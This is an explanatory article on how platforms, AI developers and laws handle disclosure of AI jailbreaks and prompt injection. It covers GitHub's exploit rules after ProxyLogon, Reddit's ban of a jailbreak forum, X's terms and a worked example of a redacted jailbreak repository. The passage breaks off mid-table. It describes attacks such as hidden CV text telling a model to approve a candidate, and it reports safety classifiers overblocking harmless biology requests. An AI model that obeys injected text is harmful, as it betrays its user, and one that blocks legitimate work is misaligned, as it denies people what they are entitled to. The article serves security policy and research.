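# Platform Policies on Sharing AI Exploits and Their Effects on Security Research

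## What AI exploits are and who decides whether they are shared

An AI exploit is a method or piece of code that uses a flaw in an AI system to make the system do something its owner meant to prevent. Many target large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. AI developers, the companies that train and offer these models, train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making biological weapons. Anthropic, which makes Claude, acknowledged in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that models remain vulnerable despite this training. Some developers therefore add a safety classifier, a separate AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks harmful ones. People find ways past these classifiers too. Some work for the developer or hope for a reward from it, some are academics or hobbyists, and some mean harm.

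Whoever finds an exploit has to decide whether to report it to the developer, publish it or keep it private. Other parties shape that decision. A developer can pay for private reports or ban the account of someone who probes its model. A host (a site that carries users' posts, such as GitHub or Reddit) can remove a post. An academic conference can reject a paper, and a government can outlaw some kinds of testing. Security researchers have debated the same choice for ordinary software since at least the early 1990s, and much of the vocabulary for AI comes from that debate.

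### The main kinds of exploit

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to give help that its safeguards were meant to block. Suppose a school runs a homework tutor on a language model and instructs it to give hints but never final answers. A pupil who finds a phrasing that makes the tutor give the final answer has jailbroken it. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), classifies jailbreaks as a kind of "direct prompting attack" and lists them under "misuse enablement", its category for attempts to get round the limits on what a model may produce.

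A universal jailbreak is a single jailbreak that works across a wide range of harmful requests. In the school's case, one phrasing would unlock the answers in history, chemistry and everything else. Anthropic argued in *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* (2026) that universal jailbreaks carry the greatest risk of real-world harm, which makes sense if a dangerous project needs answers to many questions. How wide the range must be is a matter of convention. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if its success rate is above 75% in at least one of the areas of misuse it covers. By that standard, the testers found many universal jailbreaks in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Whether testers find any depends on who is searching, though. In the two weaker models, a search guided by experts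 found roughly ten times as many as a random one.

In prompt injection, by contrast, someone hides instructions in material that an AI system reads to make it act against its user or operator. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate's CV contains invisible text telling the model to approve it. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) complained that people keep confusing prompt injection with jailbreaking, and wrote in a headline that the two "are not the same thing".

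The difference matters for disclosure because the victims differ. A jailbreaker is the model's user, and any harm usually falls on third parties, who can do little even if they know a jailbreak exists. The recruiter is a user under attack, and could stop giving CVs to the model after learning of the flaw.

A proof of concept is a demonstration, often code, that someone can exploit a flaw. The pupil might film the tutor giving away the answer to a sum, or write a short script that extracts the answer every time. Either one proves the flaw is real, but only the script makes it easier for other pupils to exploit.

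### From discovery to use

If the pupil's phrasing also gets past more important safeguards in the commercial model underneath the tutor, the exploit can go through six stages: discovery, reporting, fixing, publication, copying and use.

The finder opens the first stage, but the developer has a say in who gets to look, through its terms of use and its decisions about who may test. Governments have a say through laws on unauthorised access to computers. Reporting is again up to the finder, provided there is somewhere to report to. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Even experienced researchers struggled to work out where a report should go, and the study links this confusion to the many jailbreaks that people simply post on social media. (The terms of the reporting programmes are a subject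 of their own.)

Only the developer can fix a model that it runs on its own computers, but a government can force it to act faster. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that a jailbreak prompted US export controls on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and that the model returned on 1 July with a new classifier.

More parties can restrict publication than any other stage. A finder who has signed a non-disclosure agreement, a contract that forbids revealing findings without permission, may be unable to publish. A conference can accept a paper on the condition that it leaves out certain details, and a host can refuse the post. After publication, the host can delete the original and any copies on its own service, but not copies that readers have saved. At the last stage, when people use the method, the developer can act again by monitoring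 its own service for the method and closing the accounts of people who use it. Police and courts can act against those who cause harm with it.

A finding does not have to go through these stages in order. Someone may post a jailbreak without ever reporting it, and criminals may use one for months before any researcher notices. Blocking one finder from a stage also does not stop someone else who finds the same flaw independently.

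### Why fixing a model differs from patching software

Programmers usually fix a flaw in ordinary software by correcting the faulty lines of code and sending users the new version, called a patch, which removes the flaw if the correction is right. A language model's refusals are learned behaviour, spread over billions of numbers adjusted during training rather than written in particular lines of code, and a developer that trains the model against one jailbreak cannot be sure that a reworded version will fail.

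OpenAI once said it kept model security issues out of its bug bounty, the programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, because they "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly" (quoted in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, 2025). Google similarly argued that the risk of abuse often comes with the product. This argument has some merit, but it is also convenient for a company that would otherwise have to pay for the reports.

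Prompt injection may be even harder to fix. David C compares it with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a box on a web page. Programmers learned to prevent it by using queries that keep commands and user input apart, so that the database never runs the input as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation, because it receives instructions and data as one stream of text and predicts the next piece from that stream. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of this sort, and advises designers to limit what a system can do after it has read text from strangers. This complicates disclosure, because a promise to publish "once it is fixed" then sets no date.

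The fix for a jailbreak is often a new or stricter safety classifier, which a developer can add without retraining the model. This can work well. The classifier introduced with Fable 5's return blocks the technique in question in over 99% of cases, according to Poireault. But classifiers also block harmless requests, as Anthropic's 2025 prototype often did. Anthropic reported that an updated version raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by only 0.38% but added 23.7% to computing costs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes its successor, which brought refusals down to 0.05% of real traffic.

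Averages like these don't show which fields the refusals affect most. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that Anthropic cut the model's blocks on biology by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work (work useful to both attackers and defenders) such as virology. So Anthropic itself later judged that most of its biology blocks had been unnecessary. Haste probably makes overblocking worse, because a developer facing a jailbreak that is already public has a strong reason to block broadly first and narrow the block later, which leaves biologists' legitimate requests blocked in the meantime.

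A jailbreak may also work on models from several companies. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) found that success on a second model depends on how strong the jailbreak is on the first and how similar the two models' internal representations are. A fix at one company doesn't protect the other companies' models, and those companies may not hear of the problem. Longpre and colleagues saw little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors, so a finder who wants every affected company to know must notify each one separately. If the finder tells one developer, waits for its fix and then publishes, the other companies may learn of the jailbreak at the same time as people who would misuse it.

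A flaw in ordinary software can also affect several products, but coordinators such as the CERT Coordination Center pass reports on to the companies concerned. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes similar centres for AI, where developers and government agencies would subscribe to reports of the kinds of flaw that concern them.

Open-weight models are models whose weights, the numbers learned in training, anyone can download and run. When a developer fixes a model on its own servers, every user gets the fix at once. But the developer cannot recall a downloaded copy, force an update to it or see how its owner uses it, so there is no date after which a jailbreak for these copies becomes safe to publish. It is less clear how much a published jailbreak adds to the danger, because someone who has the weights can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. NIST lists this route to misuse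 separately from jailbreaking.

### Three choices and the dispute behind them

Someone who finds an exploit has three basic options. Full disclosure means publishing all the details at once, whether or not a fix exists. Coordinated disclosure means telling the affected developer first and publishing after a fix or an agreed deadline. The private period in between is called the embargo. Indefinite secrecy means never publishing.

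The software world argued about disclosing flaws for two decades. The US government had the CERT Coordination Center set up in 1988 after the Morris worm, an early self-spreading program. Scott Chasin started the mailing list Bugtraq in 1993, partly because of dissatisfaction with the centre. Its policy was to publish flaws whether or not the software company had responded.

In October 2001, Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, sharply criticised that practice in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (Culp, 2001). He pointed to five recent worms, including Code Red and Nimda, that all exploited flaws for which someone had published step-by-step instructions. Some reused the published code down to the file names. Culp also argued that publication did little to help defenders. Patches had been available for up to a year before some of the attacks, but few people had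 installed them, and an administrator can install a patch without knowing how the flaw works.

The identical file names are good evidence that the worm writers copied published material, which saved them work. They don't show whether the writers would have managed without it. Culp, whose employer made some of the software under attack, acknowledged that worms would still be possible without publication.

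The cryptographer Bruce Schneier replied the next month in *Crypto-Gram*, describing the dispute as "bug secrecy vs. full disclosure" (Schneier, 2001). He argued for disclosure at more length in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007). According to that essay, companies used to ignore private reports and sometimes threatened the people who sent them. When researchers announced a flaw but withheld the details, companies called it "theoretical", and they released patches only once researchers published everything. Schneier gives an economic explanation. Insecure software costs its users far more than it costs its maker, so the maker acts when bad publicity makes the flaw its own problem. He therefore argues that private reporting works only while the finder can credibly threaten to publish. The essay gives no figures, but its reasoning is not specific to software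 and would also apply to an AI developer that fails to act on a jailbreak report.

Companies were by then calling private reporting "responsible disclosure", which implied that people who disclosed in other ways were irresponsible. Microsoft dropped the term in 2010. Under its *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010), the finder reports privately to the company or to a coordinator, so that the company can test a fix before details are published. If attacks have already begun, the finder and the company can warn the public earlier, focusing on how users can protect themselves. Katie Moussouris, who explained the change in Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010), added a fallback for companies that do not respond: an advisory with limited details and no proof of concept. Microsoft set no fixed deadline, but the finder and the company were to "try to agree"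 on one.

Other organisations did set deadlines, and these are now getting shorter. Since 2021 Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, had given companies 90 days to produce a patch and users a further 30 to install it. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that the team will now publish flaws 90 days after reporting them, whether or not they have been patched, with a few exceptions. The limit will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Anthropic, whose models find flaws in other people's software, went further in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). From January 2027 it will allow 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, down from 90, with exceptions for software that is hard to update.

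Both give the same reason. An embargo protects users only while nobody else has the details, and AI has made it more likely that a second party will find the same flaw during the embargo. Anthropic reports more rediscovery but gives no rate. Silvanovich phases in the cut because software companies told Project Zero that a sudden one would expose unfixed flaws to attackers, and that some companies might stop trying to meet the deadline at all.

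These deadlines cover software flaws and are not straightforward to apply to jailbreaks. The argument from rediscovery still holds reasonably well, since a phrasing that one person finds may occur to another. But deadlines are also meant to speed up fixes, and they do less good when the developer has no complete fix to offer.

Indefinite secrecy looks most attractive in those cases. Schneier (2008), in *Boston Court's Meddling With "Full Disclosure" Is Unwelcome*, objected that it works only if nobody else finds the flaw and nothing leaks. He also thought that companies protected by secrecy exaggerate how secure their products are, and that customers cannot tell.

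That last objection applies directly to AI developers, who publish figures on how well their safeguards hold. An outsider who wants to check that a classifier stops 99% of attempts with some technique needs the technique. A rival developer needs it to test its own model for the same weakness, and anyone who wants to misuse either model needs it too. With ordinary software, a company can often tell users to install an update without explaining the flaw behind it, as Culp wanted. A jailbreak is harder to share with only some of these people, because it may be just a way of wording a request, and a description exact enough for another company's engineers to test is usually exact enough to use. The finder can send the wording privately to the companies affected and publish only the success rate, but then the public cannot check it.

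## What code hosts, forums and social networks allow

People usually publish exploits on sites they don't own, and the sites' owners can remove them. The most important of these sites is GitHub, the largest for sharing program code, with over 100 million users according to *Nuances and Challenges of Moderating a Code Collaboration Platform* (Tucker, Coogan and Pace, 2024). GitHub belongs to Microsoft, whose own products are frequent targets of the exploits posted there. In 2021, GitHub rewrote its rules on exploits after researchers protested against its removal of one piece of code. It did so in public, so its reasoning is unusually easy to follow. Reddit and the social network X both acted against jailbreaking in the winter of 2025–26 and explained their decisions much less.

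### The ProxyLogon removal

ProxyLogon is a set of four flaws in Microsoft Exchange, email server software that thousands of companies run on their own machines. Hafnium, a hacking group backed by the Chinese state, began exploiting the flaws in January 2021. Microsoft disclosed them and issued emergency patches at the start of March. A week later, the security firm Palo Alto Networks estimated that 125,000 servers were still unpatched. By mid-March, at least ten groups of Hafnium's calibre were exploiting the flaws, according to Packet Storm's *Critics Fume After Github Removes Exploit Code For Exchange Vulnerabilities* (2021), a copy of an Ars Technica report.

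On 10 March Nguyen Jang, an independent researcher in Vietnam, posted a proof of concept on GitHub that combined two of the four flaws. GitHub took it down within hours. It explained that the code exploited "a recently disclosed vulnerability that is being actively exploited" (Vice, *Researcher Publishes Code to Exploit Microsoft Exchange Vulnerabilities on GitHub*). In the same statement, GitHub acknowledged that such code has value for research and teaching.

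It is not clear how dangerous the code was. Jang said it would crash with errors if run as posted, and that this was deliberate, according to Malwarebytes' *ProxyLogon PoC becomes a game of whack-a-mole* (2021). But three other researchers got it to work with some adjustments, so it would probably have stopped a beginner and slowed an expert down a little. Jang told Vice that the removal was acceptable, and that publishing the code was meant to frighten administrators into patching before it was too late.

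Other researchers were angrier than Jang. Dave Kennedy, who founded the security firm TrustedSec, objected that Microsoft had removed a researcher's code "against their own product" when a patch was already out. Tavis Ormandy of Google's Project Zero conceded that nobody can share such tools with professionals without also sharing them with attackers, but thought the benefits outweighed the risks. He cited Metasploit, a free toolkit of exploits for many patched flaws that both defenders and criminals use. Katie Moussouris, who had explained Microsoft's disclosure policy in 2010 and now ran her own company, argued that public exploit code can push organisations into patching. CyberScoop's *GitHub removes researcher's Exchange Server exploit, sparking industry debate* includes her comments and the reply that some small organisations lack the staff to patch quickly, however frightened they are.

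Kennedy's point about the patch is the weakest of these. A patch protects only the servers that have installed it, and Marcus Hutchins, a researcher at the security firm Kryptos Logic, replied that more than 50,000 had not. He called it reckless to release a nearly complete exploit at that time. Matt Graeber of the security firm Red Canary objected more mildly, saying that researchers could study the exploit privately and publish advice on defence.

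The benefit of the removal is less clear. State-backed groups already had working exploits. Others could make their own, since the firm Praetorian had published how to find the flaws by comparing the software before and after the patch. The people most likely to gain from Jang's code were criminals who could adapt an exploit but not write one, and they could still find copies elsewhere. Vumetric's *Microsoft's GitHub under fire after disappearing proof-of-concept exploit for critical Microsoft Exchange* (2021) noted that the code was still on GitLab, a competitor. The security company Tenable complained in *GitHub's Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community* that the removal stopped defenders from analysing the exploit, and argued that attackers would obviously still have access. These two complaints are in tension, because defenders could also use any copy that attackers found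 on GitLab.

The suspicion of bias was more serious. Some researchers said that GitHub left up exploits for other companies' software and removed this one because Microsoft owned both GitHub and the targeted software. Hutchins disputed this and said he had seen GitHub remove code aimed at other companies' products. But GitHub's rule at the time banned any content that "contains or installs any active malware or exploits". Read literally, the rule covered Metasploit and much of the other security research on the site, but GitHub left that material up. When a host enforces a rule against only a small share of the content that breaks it, outsiders can't tell whether a removal was principled or self-interested.

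### How GitHub rewrote the rule

Seven weeks after the removal, GitHub published draft rules and asked for comments in *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware* (2021). The company also had the opposite problem, because anyone could upload malware, label it security research and expect GitHub's staff to leave it alone, as The Record's *GitHub to review its exploit-hosting policy in light of recent scandal* pointed out.

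GitHub's draft policy would have banned malware and exploits "in support of ongoing and active attacks that are causing harm". GitHub meant this to be narrower than the old rule, but most commenters thought it was worse. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Community Unhappy With GitHub's Proposed Policy Updates* quotes Robert Graham of Errata Security, who said that attackers' programs already downloaded Graham's code automatically. That alone might have put Graham in breach of the draft. Jason Lang of TrustedSec asked who would decide what counts as harm, since one person might call a single proof of concept harmful and another might call all of Metasploit harmful.

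A GitHub representative, vollmera (2021), posted the draft on the site, and the full discussion took place under it. One commenter brought up mimikatz, a tool that exposes weaknesses in how Windows handles passwords. It has helped to get those weaknesses fixed, but nearly every attacker uses it too, so it supports an active attack every day of the year. Another commenter pointed out that some viruses from the 1990s still infect old industrial machines, and asked whether those attacks were "ongoing".

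GitHub's draft also asked people who post risky research to name a security contact. Commenters objected that a researcher may need to stay anonymous, for instance to force a fix from a company that might sue. GitHub also reserved the right to restrict an exploit that still posed a risk if GitHub was receiving abuse reports about it and the software's maintainers were working on a fix. One commenter predicted that companies would use this to press for the removal of anything that embarrassed them. The fear was reasonable, because a host that restricts exploits until a fix is ready is enforcing an embargo, even if the finder never agreed to one.

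Mike Hanley, GitHub's chief security officer, replied that the company did not want to judge people's intentions or dictate how they disclosed flaws. GitHub published the final version in June 2021. According to GitHub's *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research*, it explicitly permits dual-use security research, defines what counts as harm, includes a right of appeal and makes the security contact optional. The current rule no longer includes the sentence about maintainers working on a fix. The Hacker News called the revision a direct result of the criticism over ProxyLogon.

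GitHub had commercial reasons to listen. Some commenters warned that security researchers might leave the site. Tucker and colleagues add that GitHub earns its money from subscriptions and computing charges rather than advertising, so it gains little from policing what a project is about and would be hurt considerably if developers left.

### What the rule covers now

GitHub's rule bans using the platform "in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause technical harms". GitHub's examples are delivering malicious programs to victims, organising denial-of-service attacks (which flood a service with traffic until it fails) and running the servers from which an attacker controls infected machines. The rule also makes an allowance for research and lets GitHub restrict access in emergencies.

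"Technical harms" means only overconsumption of resources, physical damage, downtime, denial of service or data loss. This does not clearly include spying, which is what the first ProxyLogon attackers were doing, unless "data loss" covers copying data.

Most jailbreaks fall outside the definition. If someone uses a published jailbreak to get instructions for making a toxin, the harm may be enormous, but no computer goes down and nobody loses data. Prompt injection fits better, because an injected instruction that makes an AI assistant delete its user's files causes data loss. A repository that delivers such instructions to victims would break the rule. GitHub wrote the rule in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, to address attacks on computers, and this part of it gives the company little ground for removing a jailbreak. GitHub would have to rely on a more general rule, such as its ban on content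 that promotes unlawful activities.

GitHub allows dual-use content and anything people post for research into vulnerabilities, malware or exploits. It gives no test for what counts as dual-use. It assumes good intentions and bans only projects "with no implicit or explicit dual-use purpose prior to the abuse occurring". The last few words resolve Graham's objection, because an owner whose tool had a legitimate use when posted does not break the rules if a criminal later misuses it. The purpose can be implicit, so the owner need not have written it down.

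The allowance does not seem to extend to npm, a registry that GitHub owns and from which programmers' tools automatically fetch and run JavaScript packages. GitHub describes npm as a place for installing and running code and "not for research". That makes sense, because a person has to choose to run an exploit from a repository, whereas a package on npm can run unnoticed inside somebody's product. GitHub separately forbids people to use its servers to gain unauthorised access to any other service. Work that a bug bounty permits does not count as unauthorised, provided it affects only the organisation that runs the bounty.

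### Restriction, removal and appeal

GitHub may restrict access even to dual-use content in what it calls rare cases of very widespread abuse, when attackers are fetching the exploit from GitHub itself during a live campaign. It usually starts by requiring a login, which stops malware from downloading the content automatically but still lets researchers with an account get it. Disabling or removing the content is a last resort. GitHub says it will contact the owner where possible and make restrictions temporary where feasible, and that it does not aim to remove every copy from the site.

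Jang's code would have a better chance under this rule, which depends on whether attacks use the posted copy. GitHub's statement in March 2021 mentioned attacks on the flaw, but none that used Jang's copy. However, Jang posted the code as a gist, GitHub's format for sharing a single snippet outside a full project. GitHub cannot put a gist behind a login, so it would have to take the snippet down to restrict it. A researcher who expects a restriction is better off using a full repository.

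Tucker and colleagues list several measures GitHub can take short of removing a repository. It can leave the repository out of its recommendations, show a warning that readers must click through, block access in one country or limit access to the owner's collaborators. It can also suspend an account while leaving that person's code up for others. But its moderators cannot hide or edit a single file, so one unacceptable file can lead them to restrict or remove the whole repository.

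An owner who loses access can request reinstatement, which means accepting that there was a violation and offering to correct it, or file an appeal, which means disputing the violation. Under GitHub's stated process, the owner has six months to appeal and can argue that the decision was mistaken, that the content broke no law or rule, or that the penalty was too severe. A human must decide the appeal, and if the employee who made the original decision wants to reject it, a colleague must review it independently. GitHub promises to answer every legitimate appeal but sets no deadline, which is a weakness because a proof of concept may be useful to defenders for only a few days. Users in the European Union may be able to take the dispute to an outside body under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

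These protections depend largely on GitHub's good faith, because GitHub also keeps "full discretion" over how it responds to violations. Its published figures are of little use for checking that good faith. According to GitHub's *Appeals and other reinstatements*, the counts of abuse-related reinstatements exclude spam, phishing and malware cases. If GitHub records a removed exploit as malware, the counts would not include a successful appeal.

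### Removals that GitHub reversed

Tucker and colleagues describe two well-known cases, neither under the exploit rule, in which GitHub took down legitimate code and later restored it. In 2020 GitHub removed youtube-dl, a popular program for downloading videos, after the Recording Industry Association of America, the trade body of US record companies, complained that it broke a copyright law against bypassing technical locks. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, then explained that youtube-dl did not bypass any such lock and that people used it for archiving, journalism and accessibility. GitHub restored the program after the maintainer also dealt with test examples that referred to copyrighted works. GitHub now gives every complaint of this type a legal and technical review. A copyright complaint can therefore bring down a project that publishes ways past a safeguard,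 even if the dual-use rule would protect it.

The other case began in March 2024, when an engineer, Andres Freund, discovered that someone had hidden a backdoor in xz, a compression library that many versions of Linux use. GitHub disabled the project and blocked both of its maintainers. This protected people who might have unknowingly downloaded the backdoor, but it also hindered researchers trying to work out what the backdoor did. One of the maintainers, Lasse Collin, turned out to be innocent, so GitHub unblocked him and left him to restore the original code. It is hard to fault GitHub for acting first, since the danger was immediate and the reversal was quick.

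Students of web design often have to copy an existing website as an exercise. The copy can look exactly like a phishing site, a fake page that steals passwords, so people mistakenly report it. In December 2023 GitHub decided to allow these copies if the student writes the code, the site collects no data and a prominent notice explains what the site is. Tucker and colleagues acknowledge that removing every copied site would have been less work for GitHub's moderators.

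GitHub is cautious about removing code partly because removal can break other programs that depend on it, sometimes a great many. This concern applies only weakly to collections of jailbreak prompts, which are mostly text, because few products would stop working if one disappeared. It applies more strongly to widely used programs for testing AI models.

### A stricter rule for synthetic media

GitHub has a separate, much stricter rule for AI tools that produce certain kinds of content. It proposed the rule in April 2024, when the company was worried about AI-generated disinformation in an election year and fake sexual images of real people. The current version covers the use of language models or other synthetic media tools to make sexual material involving minors, violent extremist propaganda, or sexually explicit media of people who have not consented.

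A project breaks the rule if it is "designed for" such a use or if it encourages, supports or suggests one "in any way". The rule does not require an attack, a victim or evidence that anyone used the tool. GitHub considers how the owner has configured and marketed the project, what is in its documentation, where its links lead and what help the maintainers give users.

GitHub's synthetic media rule is much stricter than its exploit rule, under which it gives owners the benefit of the doubt and waits for abuse. A project can break the synthetic media rule through its presentation alone, and the text has no explicit exception for research. Tucker and colleagues say that GitHub modelled the rule on its approach to malware and still permits valuable research. They also report that after the rule took effect in May 2024, GitHub removed some projects outright and gave other owners a chance to make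 changes. Researchers therefore have some room in practice, but they would have to rely on the moderators' judgement rather than on the rule's wording.

GitHub's synthetic media rule therefore covers jailbreaks unevenly. It clearly applies to a jailbreak that gets an image model to undress a photograph of a real person, if its owner advertises that use, but not to one that gets a chatbot to explain how to culture a pathogen, which could do far more harm. The rule reflects the abuses that were in the news when GitHub wrote it more than how dangerous each kind of abuse is.

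### Reddit's ban of r/ChatGPTJailbreak

In December 2025 Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, a forum of more than 229,000 members for sharing ways to bypass AI models' safeguards. Visitors found a notice that the community had broken Rule 8, which PiunikaWeb describes as usually covering interference with the normal use of Reddit. PiunikaWeb also reported that members said Reddit had given no warning.

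Rule 8 seems a strange rule to cite if Reddit objected to harmful content or to encouragement to break another company's terms. A post about getting around ChatGPT's filters may be dangerous, but it does not obviously stop anyone from using Reddit. The notice did not say which posts were at fault, and no further explanation from Reddit has surfaced.

PiunikaWeb passes on speculation that Reddit banned the forum because jailbreak prompts might interfere with its deals to share data with companies such as OpenAI, since a model that trains on Reddit posts, or reads them, could pick up the prompts. That would explain why Reddit chose Rule 8, but nobody has produced evidence for it. RoboRhythms' *r/ChatGPTJailbreak Banned After Rule 8 Enforcement* asserts that Reddit wanted to send a message and to hide how weak AI safeguards are. Its main argument is that the forum had existed openly for years,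 but a recent change in what members posted could also explain the ban. PiunikaWeb goes further and describes what looks like a coordinated effort by the major platforms, including GitHub. However, it names no repository that GitHub removed, and GitHub's published rules are evidence against the claim.

The ban was broader and less open than GitHub's approach, which is to act on one repository at a time. Reddit closed an entire forum, including years of discussion that must have contained complaints about needless refusals and warnings about prompt injection as well as working jailbreaks. Some of the members moved to Discord. Moderators of similar forums learned very little about how to avoid a ban, because the notice cited a rule without naming an offending post.

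### What X's terms forbid

X announced new terms of service on 16 December 2025, and they took effect on 15 January 2026. X's summary, *Updates to our Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), mentions "additional prohibitions against interfering with the services" and states that users are responsible for their prompts and for what they obtain with them. The summary does not mention jailbreaking, but CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone* quotes a clause in the terms that counts as misuse any attempt to bypass the platform's controls, including through "jailbreaking" and "prompt engineering, or injection". The comparable list in the 2024 terms had no such wording. According to PiunikaWeb, users who break the clause can lose their accounts.

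The clause prohibits attempts to bypass X's controls and lists prompt engineering, which normally just means wording a request carefully, as one means of doing so. A user who carefully words a request to Grok, the chatbot built into X, breaks the rule only if the aim is to get past a safeguard.

On its wording, the clause probably does not cover a post on X that describes a jailbreak of another company's model. It forbids attempts to bypass X's own controls, and explaining how a researcher got past Claude's safeguards is not such an attempt. A broader clause, quoted by Dr_Jeff in *You are prohibited from attempting to gain unauthorized access to other computer*, an entry on a site that annotates terms of service, bans testing the vulnerability of "any system or network" while using X. That could cover tests of other companies' systems, but it does not ban writing about a test.

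On X, describing an attack is harder to separate from carrying one out than it is elsewhere, because Grok reads posts when users ask about them. Suppose a researcher posts the full text of a jailbreak that worked on another company's model, and another user asks Grok to explain the post. If Grok follows the jailbreak, the post has worked as a prompt injection, whether or not the researcher intended that. The word "attempts" should protect researchers who did not intend it. To be safe, researchers can post a description or a picture with the key wording removed.

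X announced new terms in September 2026, which took effect on 9 October. The summary in X's *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026) lists no change to the ban on jailbreaking, which suggests that the ban still applies. The new terms make users responsible for features that act autonomously on their behalf, so a researcher who uses an AI agent to look for weaknesses on X could not easily avoid responsibility for what the agent tried.

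The old complaint about GitHub and Microsoft also applies to X. Grok's developer is an affiliate of X, and the clause restricts the people best placed to find faults in the group's own product. There is nothing sinister about a company forbidding attacks on its own service, but the quoted wording makes no exception for good-faith research, so anyone who reports a jailbreak of Grok on X also admits to breaching the terms.

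### The rules side by side

The table shows how the three hosts' rules would apply to someone who carries out a bypass, describes one, or distributes the means to do it.

| Host and rule | Doing | Describing | Distributing | Test applied | Research exception | Notice and appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub: exploits in repositories | Bans use of its servers for attacks or unauthorised access | Allows it | Allows it, unless it directly supports an active, unlawful attack | Technical harm, with no dual-use purpose beforehand | Explicit; separate allowance for bug bounty work | Contacts the owner where possible; six months to appeal |
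| GitHub: npm packages | Same ban | Not what npm is for | Research allowance does not seem to apply | Same ban on direct support of attacks | None apparent | Same right of appeal |
| GitHub: synthetic media tools | Concerns projects, not individual use | Bans projects that suggest a forbidden use | Bans tools for three kinds of content | The whole project in context | None in the text; some in practice | Some owners got a chance to make changes; same right of appeal |
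| Reddit: Rule 8, as PiunikaWeb reported it | Bans interference with normal use of Reddit | Closed a forum devoted to it | Closed the same forum | Unknown | None known | Members reported no warning |
| X: 2026 terms, as CryptoSlate quoted them | Bans attempts to bypass X's controls | No mention | No mention | An attempt to bypass | None in the quoted clause | X can close the account; EU and UK users can contest some decisions |

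ConductAtlas' *X Terms of Service*, a machine-generated summary of X's October 2026 terms, mentions an internal complaints process and rights under EU and UK law.

### A worked example: a repository of redacted jailbreaks

Suppose a researcher has collected 200 jailbreak prompts and wants to help companies test their chatbots. The researcher removes the wording that makes each prompt work and posts the rest on GitHub with a short script. The script sends complete prompts from a private file to a chatbot and counts how many get a forbidden answer.

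The repository easily satisfies GitHub's exploit rule because it does not support any live attack, and testing one's own chatbot is a legitimate purpose that existed before any abuse. The redaction makes almost no difference, because complete jailbreaks would also be allowed, since the harm they do is rarely technical. GitHub recommends, but does not require, a description of the risky content and a way to contact the researcher. The researcher should still include both, because someone with a complaint may then write to them before reporting the project.

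A few changes to the script would make it riskier. If it came with a list of companies' customer-service chatbots and attacked them by default, it would look much more like a tool for attacks than for testing. If hundreds of people ran it at once and a chatbot collapsed under the load, that would be downtime, which is on GitHub's list of technical harms. The researcher would probably not have broken the rule, given the project's original purpose, but GitHub could put the repository behind a login until the attack stopped. And if the researcher ran the script on GitHub's own computers, which the site offers for automated tests, the ban on using its servers for unauthorised access would come in. The target would have to be the researcher's own chatbot, or one whose owner permits the test. (The AI developer's terms may impose further limits, whatever the host allows.)

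Publishing the script on npm would be convenient for users, but the script would lose the protection for research. The researcher can instead keep it in the repository, where people can download it.

The synthetic media rule needs the most care. If 15 of the 200 prompts are for producing sexual images of real people, the documentation has to list that category, and a moderator could read the list as suggesting that use. Redaction helps here, since a prompt that doesn't work is hard to present as a tool. Keeping those 15 in a separate repository or leaving them out would also be sensible, because GitHub's moderators can't hide one file, and a complaint about the 15 could make the other 185 unavailable. If that happened, the researcher could delete the 15 and ask for reinstatement, or leave them in and appeal. Reinstatement is probably faster, but it means accepting that there was a violation.

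The researcher then wants to tell people about the project. On X, posting a link with a summary of the results seems safe under the quoted clause, as long as the results concern other companies' models. Running the script against Grok through X would be a breach, even if the researcher meant well and published nothing. On Reddit, the researcher can't tell beforehand whether a post is allowed, because there is no stated standard to check it against. A link in a general computer security forum might stay up for years, as r/ChatGPTJailbreak did.

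## What researchers risk under contract and law

A platform may host a post about a jailbreak even if the researcher had no right to look for the jailbreak. Most commercial models run on the developer's computers, so testing one means opening an account and agreeing to the developer's terms. Laws on computer crime and on breaking digital locks also apply, and most of them are older than chatbots. Researchers are much more likely to lose an account than to end up in court, but few want to risk a court case under an unclear law.

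### What developers' terms forbid

Developers commonly ban users from bypassing safeguards, as X does for Grok. Some allow it with permission, so they decide who may test their products this way. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025, for example, forbids bypassing a model's guardrails to obtain harmful output without the company's prior authorisation.

Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared five developers' terms as of November 2025. They listed every clause of Anthropic's terms, which were the most extensive, then checked the other four companies' terms against that list and added whatever was missing. Of the resulting 15 categories of restriction, only four appear in all five companies' terms: illegal activity, incitement to violence, child safety and "platform abuse", which often includes breaching guardrails. The table shows the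 categories that matter most to people who test safeguards.

| Category in the terms | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | DeepSeek | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform abuse, often including bypassing safeguards | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
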